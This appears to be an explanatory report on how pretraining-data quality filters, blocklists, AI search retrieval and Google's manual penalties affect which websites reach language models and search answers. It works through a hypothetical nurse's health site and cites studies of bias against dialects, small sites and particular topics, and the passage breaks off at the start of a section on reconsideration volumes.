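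They kept the top 10% of pages because models trained on those averaged 41.0 across 22 benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Keeping 15% gave 39.8, and keeping 20% gave 38.7. When they used Wikipedia as the good examples, the average fell to 35.7. This is a sensible way to build a better model, but a low score mainly means that a publisher's page doesn't read like a chatbot's answer. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that a classifier built the same way may have learned in an experiment to treat the news-article format as low quality, because the random pages it was trained on included many well-written articles.

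The DataComp-LM team also tried keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a score based on links. Models trained on those pages did slightly worse than models trained without that filter, so links seem to be a poor guide to what a model can learn from a page, even though they help decide which pages Common Crawl collects.

Later developers have borrowed heavily from both projects. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) covers a German dataset built with FineWeb-Edu's English scoring instructions and its cutoff of 3. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes how researchers adopted the same grading scale, labelled 50 Romanian pages by hand, and added 50 translated pages that already had FineWeb-Edu scores. They used these 100 pages to choose the model that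 would label the rest. Pages of a kind that the original instructions undervalue will therefore tend to score poorly with several developers, in several languages.

| Filter | Where the labels came from | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3 70B's scores for 460,000 pages | Pages scoring 3 or more, about 9% of tokens |
| *DataComp-LM* | Chatbot answers and Reddit explanations, against random pages | Top 10% of pages |
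| *Gaperon* (2025), a French-English model | 500,000 annotated pages | Top 10% of an English collection |
| Beam, an English and multilingual model from 2026 | A language model's labels for several hundred thousand pages | Top 45% of the English text that survived the rules |

Gaperon's classifier reached an F1 of 75%, lower than FineWeb-Edu's, though the two figures come from different labels and aren't strictly comparable.

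### How good the classifiers are

The best outside test of these classifiers is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company hand-picked a small set of clearly good and clearly bad pages that were likely to fool a classifier, such as well-written documents on taboo subjects. It then measured each classifier's AUC, the chance that a random good page outscores a random bad one. DataComp-LM's classifier got 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's got 0.52, while random guessing would get 0.5.

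Those numbers overstate how badly the classifiers do in ordinary use, because the company deliberately chose hard pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is also designed to find educational pages, which isn't quite what the test measured. On a more natural sample, the two scored 0.60 and 0.66. Reflection AI's own classifier scored 0.95 on that sample, but the labels came from the same language model used to train it. On the hard set it scored 0.91, meaning a bad page still outscored a good one about one time in eleven. Well-written pages on taboo subjects, such as leaking urine and sex after childbirth, are the kind on which the popular open classifiers did poorly.

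Some exclusions also depend on chance. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) retrained an Arabic classifier on a different random sample of good examples. The new version differed enough that the paper concluded the sample heavily influences which fields of knowledge a filter selects. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) trained three Arabic classifiers on different mixtures of examples, compared them with human labels, and found that one performed poorly. Testing that classifier only against the labels used to train it would have missed the problem.

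Developers may be moving toward looser cutoffs for their own reasons. In Reflection AI's experiments, the smallest test models did best when trained on the top three of 20 quality tiers and the largest on the top six, so the company kept nine for the full-size model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with a large enough model and long enough training, the unfiltered web gave better predictions than any of the filtered sets. By contrast, DataComp-LM had found that the ranking of datasets barely changed as models grew, up to 7 billion parameters. One possible explanation for larger models doing better with looser cutoffs is that a big training run uses up the best pages and has to repeat them, until a new mediocre page helps more than another pass over a good one. If so, cutoffs tuned on small models exclude more pages than a large model needs them to.

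### What the rules remove first

Cruder filters remove far more text than the classifiers that run after them. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model for phones, explains this usual order. The model's developers put the steps that remove the most text early, to save computation on text they would discard anyway. After Beam's developers removed duplicates, their English collection contained 47.0 trillion tokens. Rules based on measurable features of the text then cut 32.1 trillion, and the classifier cut another 8.2 trillion, leaving about one token in seven.

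Commonly used filtering rules can badly misjudge whole kinds of writing. Reflection AI applied the standard set, which dates back to DeepMind's Gopher model, to the mathematics, code and science pages in its final training mixture. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each category. The company had avoided this by first sorting pages by subject and then finding separate rules for each subject.

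To choose those rules, it used a score for efficiency. Let $\bar{q}$ be the average quality of a collection as judged by a language model, and $r$ the share of text that a rule removes. Then

$$e = \frac{\bar{q}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{q}_{\text{before}}}{r}$$

In a made-up example, pages average 2.0 on a 0-to-4 scale, a rule removes 40% of the text, and what remains averages 2.4. The efficiency is 1.0, which looks respectable, but the removed text, which averaged 1.4, could easily include thousands of pages that score 3 or 4. Before adopting a rule, staff at the company looked at samples of what each leading rule would remove, which might catch a batch of medical checklists.

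FineWeb's punctuation rule, which excludes the nurse's checklist, was one of three rules that together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The older C4 dataset used a stricter rule that deleted every line without a closing punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues rejected that rule because it removed around 30% of the tokens.

They also found that one of their filters was keeping the wrong pages. When they removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls at once, a 2013 crawl lost 90% of its text. A model trained on text they had discarded performed better than one trained on the remaining 10%, which contained many advertisements and lists of keywords. The team switched to removing duplicates within each crawl separately.

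Few teams test what they discard in this way, partly because it is hard to know what to measure. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese pages, sampled the documents that each stage removed and checked how easily four language models could predict the text. Repetitive junk turned out to be very predictable, so a predictable page wasn't necessarily a good one. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) filters line by line and states a preference for letting bad lines through over throwing good ones away, which would help the nurse.

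### Lists of addresses and words

Blocklists exclude whole sites without assessing individual pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports that its developers looked at the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and excluded unsafe or low-quality ones. They also used blacklists of sites linked to Russian propaganda and dropped sources with more than four subdomains, which they say are typically spam. A free blogging platform usually gives every user a subdomain. If the developers counted subdomains per platform, that rule would remove the nurse's blog and every other blog on the platform.

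For Russian, the developers went further. They sorted the pages into 200 groups by vocabulary, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. They reasonably wanted to keep state propaganda out of the model, but the rule also deletes pages that aren't propaganda, such as a Russian-language support site for gay teenagers or a historian's essay on the siege of Leningrad.

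Word lists have been controversial for longer. In 2019, C4's makers removed any page containing a term from a list of mostly sexual words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study of C4 by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, which documented that lists like this remove non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, as well as harmless mentions of body parts. *From Data to Device* still refers to the C4 list as an optional filter.

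In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted documents in C4 with and without the list. Their counts allow a rough estimate of the list's effect on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

| | Without the list | With the list | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Documents a program identified as African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

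The list was nearly five times as likely to remove a document if the program had put it in the second group. But the program is unreliable. When speakers of the dialect read a sample of the texts it had put in that group, they found recognisable features of African American Language in fewer than half, and in only 23% of those it had classified with the most confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Rap lyrics and keyword spam both contain plenty of swearing, so the list removed some of that 37% as its makers intended. The readers also thought that 28.9% of the texts the list let through were inappropriate for a model to learn from, so the list missed much of what it was meant to remove.

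Stranisci and colleagues tested the C4 list of sexual words and three other toxicity filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender. It flagged 61.4% of those about women and 47.3% of those about men. They conclude that filters erase marginalised groups. They may be right, but these percentages don't show how often a filter flags sentences about each group in the first place, which is the number a publisher would want.

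The researchers also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the students agreed only moderately with each other, so this figure is not the filters' error rate. The individual cases are more useful. In one, a toxicity classifier that ships with Dolma, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged a sentence explaining how a clinician scrapes a wart to look for blood clots. One student wanted to keep it because people with the condition would otherwise lose health information.

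### Who writes the pages that classifiers prefer

Classifiers can favour some writers even when they aren't designed to consider who wrote a text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) published the first large study of this, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described using for GPT-3, which was trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web pages from random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, matched to census data on each school's area.

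Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The score rose by about one point out of 100 if the share of urban residents was 14 percentage points higher, or if home values doubled. Together, the social measures explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, after allowing for length and style. Articles written in the first or second person scored about five points lower, and advice to patients is nearly always in the second person.

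Gururangan and colleagues found that the filter did not distinguish reliable news from unreliable news. It gave similar scores to about 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated highly and 7,700 from outlets they rated poorly. On essays from an English exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

*Organize the Web* tested how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from the topics and formats it selects. Wettig and colleagues sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. Models trained on pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's filter answered 54.2% of benchmark questions correctly, against 51.6% without a quality filter. Matching only FineWeb-Edu's mixture of topics and formats, and ignoring its scores for individual pages, kept up to 84% of that improvement.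 Matching DataComp-LM's mixture worked much less well, so its classifier must also measure something else about the writing.

A low score from FineWeb-Edu may therefore reflect a site's topic rather than the quality of its writing. Penedo and colleagues found that their classifier cuts back pages about travel, entertainment and business. Comparing each page only with others on its topic, as Olmo 3's developers did, should remove much of this effect, although a checklist would still be ranked against essays on the same topic.

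*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to the nurse's position. It took 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran each site, and put a random page from each site through ten filters. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

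The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can pay editors. Counsellors and psychotherapists were among the people whose pages the rules removed least, so a nurse who writes in full paragraphs may be at an advantage.

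Her bilingual pages are a bigger worry. One of the language detectors was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed a check for English. Some detectors wrongly classified names of people and places as foreign words. Others gave low scores to pages with the same text in two languages, a layout the nurse might well use for a leaflet in Cardiff. However, Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, while real pipelines apply many in a row, and several of the filters date from 2020 or earlier.

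Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer filters on web pages in African American Language and in the English they associate with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average. Length probably accounts for some of the gap, because these pages were about a third shorter and most quality classifiers in *AboutMe* gave longer pages higher scores. The program used to identify African American Language also found it in about 0.03% of a FineWeb sample and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth as much.

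The evidence is thinner for small languages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that one common filtering method effectively removes minority dialects and languages with little text online, either because software can't identify them reliably or because it learned what good text looks like from a tiny sample. *BERnaT* (2025), the only experiment here that tested whether including such text harms models, reports that adding dialects and informal writing to the training data didn't worsen results on tasks in standard Basque. The models were small and specialised, but if the finding holds elsewhere, developers may not need to exclude dialects to protect performance in the standard language.

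### Two kinds of error

Suppose FineWeb-Edu's small model gives a nurse's page a 2 when Llama would have given it a 4. That score is wrong by the filter's own standard, which is Llama's score. If she appealed, someone could settle the matter at almost no cost by having Llama score the page.

Now suppose Llama also gives it a 2, because the model was instructed to look for things that children learn at school and her subject isn't one of them. The filter has applied its standard correctly. She objects to the standard itself, so a reviewer who checks only whether the filter followed it would have to reject her appeal. The owner of the Russian support site could likewise prove that the site has nothing to do with propaganda and still lose, since the rule depends only on the page's topic.

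Bias can come from a filter misapplying its standard or from the standard itself, and a finding of bias doesn't show which. If two pages are equally educational and the one in dialect scores lower, a filter for educational value has misapplied its standard. If the developer wanted pages that resemble Wikipedia, the same gap comes from the standard itself. DataComp-LM's cutoff is even harder to appeal, because the researchers chose it to improve the finished model's benchmark scores, an aim that no single page can meet or fail.

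Developers have to fix a bad standard themselves, usually after somebody has measured its effect on a whole group of pages. For example, Reflection AI has separate rules for science and code. The company needed mathematics pages, so it looked for them without site owners having to complain, but it had less reason to look for pages written in dialect.

### Why an owner can't see the pattern

In an invented example, a collection contains a million good pages, 980,000 in standard English and 20,000 in a dialect. The developer applies one cutoff to all of them, and the filter keeps 92% of the standard English pages and 80% of the dialect pages.

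| | Standard English | Dialect | All good pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pages | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Kept | 901,600 | 16,000 | 917,600 |
| Wrongly excluded | 78,400 | 4,000 | 82,400 |
| Wrongly excluded per thousand | 80 | 200 | 82.4 |

The filter is two and a half times as likely to exclude a good page in the dialect as one in standard English. Overall, the developer wrongly excludes 82.4 of every thousand good pages, which is close to the rate for standard English alone, so auditors would need to sample the dialect separately to detect the difference.

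The owner of a dialect site is less able to notice. Say she has ten good pages and somehow learns that the filter dropped exactly two. If the filter's mistakes are independent from page to page, that happens to 30% of dialect sites with ten good pages and 15% of such sites in standard English. To tell bias from bad luck, she would need results for many other people's sites and somebody to judge which of their pages were good.

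Winning an appeal would restore her two pages without changing the cutoff. The developer could lower the cutoff for the dialect until the two rates matched, but it would first need software that can recognise the dialect, and *Data Caricatures* gives little reason to trust the software available.

### Whether anyone tells the site

Reflection AI describes Beam's web pipeline from 245 billion raw pages to the final quality tiers and mentions no step for contacting site owners. The same is true of the descriptions of Olmo 3 and FineWeb. An owner who finds her site missing could still write to a public dataset's maintainers, who might correct a wrong blocklist entry.

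Researchers who study bias mostly ask for remedies other than notice and appeal. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish their word lists and figures on how often each list flags text about different groups, and to consult members of those groups. Deas and colleagues want speakers of African American Language involved in choosing the data. Both proposals address bad standards, but neither would tell the nurse what happened to her sixty pages. Lucy and colleagues add that some people would be glad to learn that a filter had excluded their writing, because they never agreed to its use.

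Publishers can run a few of the filters themselves. Gururangan and colleagues put a demo of their rebuilt GPT-3 filter online, where anyone can paste in text and get a score. The nurse could score her checklist, then rewrite it as an essay and score it again to see what changes. Her scores would come from a copy of a 2020 filter, so they may have little to do with how the developers of a 2026 model rated her writing.

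## How AI search services choose and score sources

The nurse can't submit a page to an AI search service and see its score. But outsiders know a fair amount about how Google picks sources, because a US government lawsuit put some of its engineers' explanations on the public record. The government won the case, which accused Google of illegally keeping a monopoly in search. The most useful document is an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in which Judge Amit Mehta decided what Google had to do to restore competition. It also describes several rivals' systems.

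### Google's scores

Google's Gemini models get information from the web through a system called FastSearch. The opinion describes it as a faster version of Google Search that retrieves fewer pages and returns a short ranked list, with some loss of quality. Gemini writes its answer from that list, a step engineers call grounding. FastSearch relies on RankEmbed, a model that converts the question and each page into lists of numbers and finds pages whose numbers are close to the question's. Google trained RankEmbed on search logs and human raters' scores for search results.

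Because RankEmbed matches meaning as well as words, it should help when someone asks about "leaking when I jog" and the nurse's page says "stress incontinence". It can perform poorly on unusual questions, according to a trial exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Nayak, Google's vice-president of search, had testified earlier that a later version particularly helped with rare questions, so it's unclear how much of the weakness remains.

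Google's full search engine also uses a quality score, which its engineers call Q* ("Q star"). The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) contains notes of an explanation by Hyung-Jin Kim, who started the page quality team. The notes describe the score as "largely static and largely related to the site rather than the query". One input is PageRank, which Kim described as a measure of distance from a known good source. A low score would therefore apply to the nurse's site from one question to the next, so it is a lasting judgement that a service could tell the owner about.

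Nayak's notes give the general form of such scores. Google starts with more than 100 raw signals, or measurements, such as how often people click on a page. It builds each main score $S$ from the logarithms of raw signals $x_i$, multiplied by weights $w_i$:

$$S = \sum_i w_i \log x_i$$

Doubling a raw signal always adds the same amount to the score, $w_i \log 2$, where $w_i$ is the signal's weight. If the number of links to a site is one of the signals, going from 10 links to 20 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Google keeps the weights secret.

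Google's staff can see much more. During the call, Nayak opened a debugging screen that listed every main score for each of ten search results and could compare any two results signal by signal. Kim said engineers set the formulas and thresholds for most signals by hand so they would know what to fix when something broke. If the nurse asked why a hospital's page outranks hers in ordinary search, a Google employee could probably find out in minutes. That is an inference from a tool built for engineers, but it weakens the argument that giving reasons would cost too much.

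Google's better argument is that rivals could copy its signals. Nayak said a few hundred searches and their results would be enough for a rival to approximate some of them. On the calls, both engineers were briefing Google's own expert witness while the company was fighting an order to share data, so they had a reason to stress how easily others could copy its work. Telling one owner her own site's score would reveal very little, though spammers who own thousands of sites could pool their scores.

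The claim that Q* affects AI answers is also partly inference. Google says that AI Overviews use its ordinary ranking systems, which include Q*, but the opinion's account of FastSearch mentions only RankEmbed's signals. RankEmbed probably learned something about quality from the human raters, but neither the opinion nor the notes establish that a site with a low Q* disappears from Gemini.

### What other services search

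Microsoft's Copilot writes a search query, sends it to Bing and reads the results. A witness testified that Copilot "relies heavily on how Bing is ranking the results", so a site that ranks low in Bing will probably be missing from Copilot. Perplexity runs a search, picks out what it considers high-quality sources, ranks extracts from them and has a language model write the answer. In the testimony Mehta quotes, Perplexity's witness didn't explain how the service recognises quality.

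OpenAI asked Google to supply search results, and Google declined. Quality problems with other providers' results led OpenAI to build its own index, aiming to answer 80% of questions from it. The other 20% need obscure sources. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified that when sources are less common, "we may not know that they even exist". If ChatGPT never mentions the nurse, the most likely reason may be that OpenAI's crawler hasn't found her. In that case she would need a way to submit her web address, because she would have no score to appeal.

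Google supplies search results for grounding to Meta and to customers of its cloud service, so a demotion in Google can also affect a site in other companies' products. Google's spam scores could also spread to competitors. Judge Mehta's order requires Google to give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its index data, including each page's spam score, so that they can avoid crawling worthless pages. He refused to make Google share its quality and popularity scores.

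Suppose Google's spam score for the nurse's domain still reflects the casino that used to own it. Competitors could use a one-time copy of that score to plan their own crawling, and the copy wouldn't include a correction Google made a month later. How much this matters depends on how long they rely on the copy. The nurse can't see the score at Google or anywhere else.

### How well language models rate websites

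The model that writes an answer has also learned associations with particular websites during training. Yang and Menczer measured these associations in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, later updated with models from 2024). They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. They then compared the ratings with a combined list from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and five other expert sources.

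The models' ratings had an average Spearman's rank correlation of 0.79 with one another and only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. This measure is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Models from different companies therefore seem to differ from the experts in similar ways, which makes it less likely that a publisher wrongly excluded by one service will do better at another. These averages cover only the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated.

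The larger models often declined to rate a site because they had too little information, and all nine models rated fewer of the less popular sites. Nobody outside the companies knows whether an AI search service would treat a missing rating as neutral or as a bad sign. Some errors were simple confusions, as when five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. The foundation could correct that in one sentence if asked. Prama and Islam's *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* found that larger models often refused to rate even Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets, while smaller ones were more likely to make things up.

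*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with two expert raters, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and found that the models linked credibility to particular features of language. Yang and Menczer found a liberal bias in all nine models they tested. A model's ratings were closer to the experts' when it was instructed to answer as a political Independent than when it was given no political identity.

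Yang and Menczer treat the expert ratings as correct, so if the experts lean one way, the estimate of bias will be off by about that much. The models in both studies are now old. No AI search company has said publicly that it asks a model to rate sites this way, so the studies show what a model might contribute to a decision but not how often a live service makes the same mistake.

### Which sites AI search cites

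Studies of real answers can show which sources AI search cites, but not why. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from conversations in which people compared AI search models between March and May 2025. About 9% were to news outlets. Yang classed an outlet as left-leaning or right-leaning by which party's registered voters shared it on Twitter.

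| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| To left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| To right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| To high-quality outlets, among those with a rating | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters and the Associated Press received 35% of OpenAI's news citations. The 20 most-cited outlets received about two thirds, and the other 687 shared the remaining third, an average of about one citation in 2,100 each.

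The political gap is large, but the table can't show that politics caused it, and Yang says he can't determine the cause from outside the services. He didn't count how many relevant articles right-leaning outlets had published, and a service that selects for quality ratings would cite those outlets less if raters scored them lower. A smaller test, *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), found that ChatGPT and Claude cited mostly The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN, but the pattern was less obvious for Gemini.

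Models from the same company cited similar news outlets, with similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.99 out of 1, while scores between companies were 0.11 to 0.58. The models in Yang and Menczer's study gave sites mostly similar credibility ratings, yet services from different companies cited different outlets. This suggests that a service's index and ranking matter more than its model's associations with each site. If so, a publisher missing from one service has a better chance of appearing in another than the credibility ratings alone would imply.

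Small sites also do better in AI search outside news. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search services with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI services cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while Google and Bing returned 10.3. But the AI services spread their citations somewhat more evenly across websites and favoured less popular ones, and 37% of the domains in the study appeared only in AI search. Cited sites also tended to have easier text, more clearly structured pages and more links to reputable sources. A publisher can change all of these, but the study shows only that sites with these features are cited more, not that rewriting a page would help.

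Her Welsh pages may be at a disadvantage because of their language. Yang describes an earlier study by Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai, which found that around Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, Copilot relied heavily on English-language sources from Britain and the United States, whatever language the researchers asked in. A Welsh speaker might similarly get an answer in Welsh based on English pages, though nobody has published a test of that.

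The search step can also favour machine-written text. Developers train retrieval models (the programs that find passages matching a question) on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the relevant examples tend to be more fluent and specific than the irrelevant ones, and that machine-written passages differ from human ones in much the same way. A retriever can therefore learn to prefer a chatbot's version of the nurse's advice to her own. Training on relevant and irrelevant examples that were closer in style reduced the effect, but only a developer can make that change.

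### The same text under a different name

To separate the effect of a site's name from that of its content, researchers show a model identical text with different source labels. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) tested 12 models this way and found that several, especially larger ones, consistently picked some outlets over others. They then gave the models real articles about 3,855 news events, one each from the left, centre and right per event. When they put a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name on the right-leaning article, the models still picked that article. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes increased the skew.

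Some of this preference is sensible, since models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers but 19% for computer vision papers. A reader with a medical question might also prefer a journal to an unknown blog, because she can't check the advice herself. The preference becomes a problem when it outweighs the content of the page.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, measured how often models that do their own searching choose a worse result, depending on which sites they prefer. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. For each request, they looked for two results from different sites, one of which met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted the cases in which the model chose exactly one of them. When the model showed no clear preference for or against either site,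 it typically chose the worse result 19% of the time. That rose to 68% when the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, and fell to 2% when the preferences were reversed.

Putting a preferred site's name on identical text also raised its chance of selection, by between 19 and 65 percentage points for products, depending on the model, and by 9 to 21 points for papers. For hotels, some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the effect came from the web address alone. A free blog usually shows its platform's name in its address, so what a model has learned about the platform may help or hurt the nurse.

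Song and colleagues also showed how training can produce the preference. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from invented shops, always rewarding them for choosing the better one. When one shop sold the better product in 80% of the pairs, the trained models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time, even when the two products were equally good. When the shop had the better product in only 20% of pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. The models learned to mark down good products because of the shop that sold them, even though every training reward was correct.

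The models relied more on a site's name when a page left something out. For some, the stated reason for picking a product with no listed price was that the shop was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preferred shop's lead by 3 to 28 points in the five models Song and colleagues tested. The nurse's equivalent might be to state her qualifications and the date she last checked each page, although their study didn't cover health advice.

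She could run a rough version of the label test by repeatedly showing an open model her exercise page under her own address and under the hospital's, in both orders. She would learn something about that model, but not whether a search service had ever passed her page to it.

### Leaving sources out on purpose

NewsGuard's journalists score news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including correcting errors, labelling advertising and disclosing ownership. Not repeatedly publishing false information carries the most weight, at 22 points. NewsGuard says it contacts a site for comment before publishing a rating that marks it down, and it publishes its reasons. It will also revise a rating when a site changes its practices. No other scorer in this section gives publishers as much notice, explanation and chance to respond. Microsoft has licensed NewsGuard's ratings, but a publisher generally can't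 find out whether they affected a particular AI answer.

The ratings have also drawn NewsGuard into a dispute with the US government. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded NewsGuard's records, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). The agency says it is investigating collusion in digital advertising, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the FTC accuses NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech. NewsGuard called the demand retaliation for its ratings, an argument the FTC rejected, and sued the agency on 6 February 2026.

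NewsGuard's suit also challenges a merger settlement. Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al* describes the settlement as barring the merging advertising companies from doing business with NewsGuard. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC while the case continued because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, NewsGuard's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports that NewsGuard asked an appeals court on 30 June to reverse her decision.

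Whoever wins, the case is a poor substitute for an appeal. If advertisers stopped using NewsGuard, a conservative site with a low score could benefit without anyone checking whether the score was right. A site with an unfair score but no allies in government would get no help.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left sources out because of what they said. In February 2025 users of its chatbot, Grok, found that its standing instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction could have excluded a newspaper's fact-check while leaving its football reports alone. xAI didn't tell any publisher, but Grok would show its instructions to users who asked, and the public complaints that followed got the line removed quickly.

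Nobody outside xAI can say how many pages the instruction kept out. Models don't reliably follow instructions about sources. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* reports a test in which researchers chose ten outlets for the models to use. It classed 99.4% of Gemini's citations, 62.5% of Claude's and 24.9% of ChatGPT's as coming from elsewhere. A list of blocked sites in the search tool works better because the model never receives the pages, but it is harder for users to discover. Missing links wouldn't have alerted publishers to Grok's instruction either, if Grok cited websites as rarely while the instruction was in place as it did that summer, when Zhang and colleagues found none cited in 82% of its answers.

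### What an owner can see and contest

| What affects selection | Can the owner see it? | Can she contest it? | What rests on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the index includes her site | Yes at Google, partly elsewhere from crawler visits | She can usually fix it herself by admitting the crawler | Whether absence from one company's index affects another's answers |
| Google's quality score | No | No | Its effect on Gemini's sources |
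| Google's spam score | No | Only indirectly, if a reviewer has penalised the site | How far rivals will rely on it |
| A model's source preference | Only by experiment | No | Its effect in live AI search |
| A NewsGuard rating | Yes, if her site has one | Yes, with NewsGuard | Which AI answers use it |
| A business's list of allowed or blocked sites | Rarely | Only by asking the business | How common such lists are |

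The nurse probably can't use NewsGuard's procedure, the only real one in the table, because NewsGuard rates news and information sites with substantial audiences, and her site has sixty pages and a few local readers. The spam score is the most likely to contain a factual error she could disprove, such as one arising from the domain's past as a casino site. Google could show her that score through Search Console, where she has already proved she owns the site.

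## Google's penalties and reconsideration requests

When a reviewer at Google penalises a site, Google already notifies the owner in Search Console and lets them request reconsideration. Owners were sending these requests as early as 2010, so Google probably has the longest record of hearing appeals from websites.

### From notice to reply

Suppose the nurse has moved to the domain that once belonged to a casino. The casino's owner had paid hundreds of other sites to link to it, which breaks Google's rules, and the links are still there. Google's software or a stranger's complaint might lead a Google reviewer to check the domain. Google received nearly 230,000 reports of search spam in 2019 and acted on 82% of those it processed (Google, 2020).

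Google's *Manual Actions report*, the help page for these penalties, describes how they work. Once a reviewer decides that the domain breaks the spam policies, a notice appears in the nurse's Search Console account. It gives the type of violation ("Unnatural links to your site"), a short description and the affected addresses, which could be one folder or the whole site. Google ranks the pages lower or leaves them out of search results, without showing searchers any sign of the penalty.

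Google lets the publisher download a list of links to her site, but she has to work out which ones broke the rule. She should ask the other sites' owners to remove those, and can tell Google to disregard any that remain. If she asks Google to disregard them all without trying to get any removed, it may reject her reconsideration request. Google does not lift any of the penalty for a partial repair.

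When she has finished, she selects "Request Review" and writes an explanation. Google wants the explanation to identify the exact problem, describe the repair and document the result. Google also tells people who recently bought a site to mention that, so the nurse can include the two sentences that would clear her. Google emails her when it receives the request and when it has decided. Langton (2016), posting on a forum for site owners, quoted a Google employee who said that people check the reason for a penalty, the penalty itself and any later request.

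Reconsideration works more like parole than an appeal, because the good request that Google describes starts by admitting a fault. An owner who thinks the reviewer was wrong has no fault to admit and nothing to repair. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) does invite a request from any owner who believes an action "was taken in error", and it adds mediation for some disputes under that policy. But Google itself still decides the request, and the pages stay demoted in the meantime.

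Google may take manual action against an entire free hosting service if a large share of its pages are spam. This should worry the nurse more than the casino's links. Her sixty pages would drop along with the spammers' pages, and she couldn't fix the problem because only the hosting company can remove the other accounts.

### Volumes, waiting times and success rates

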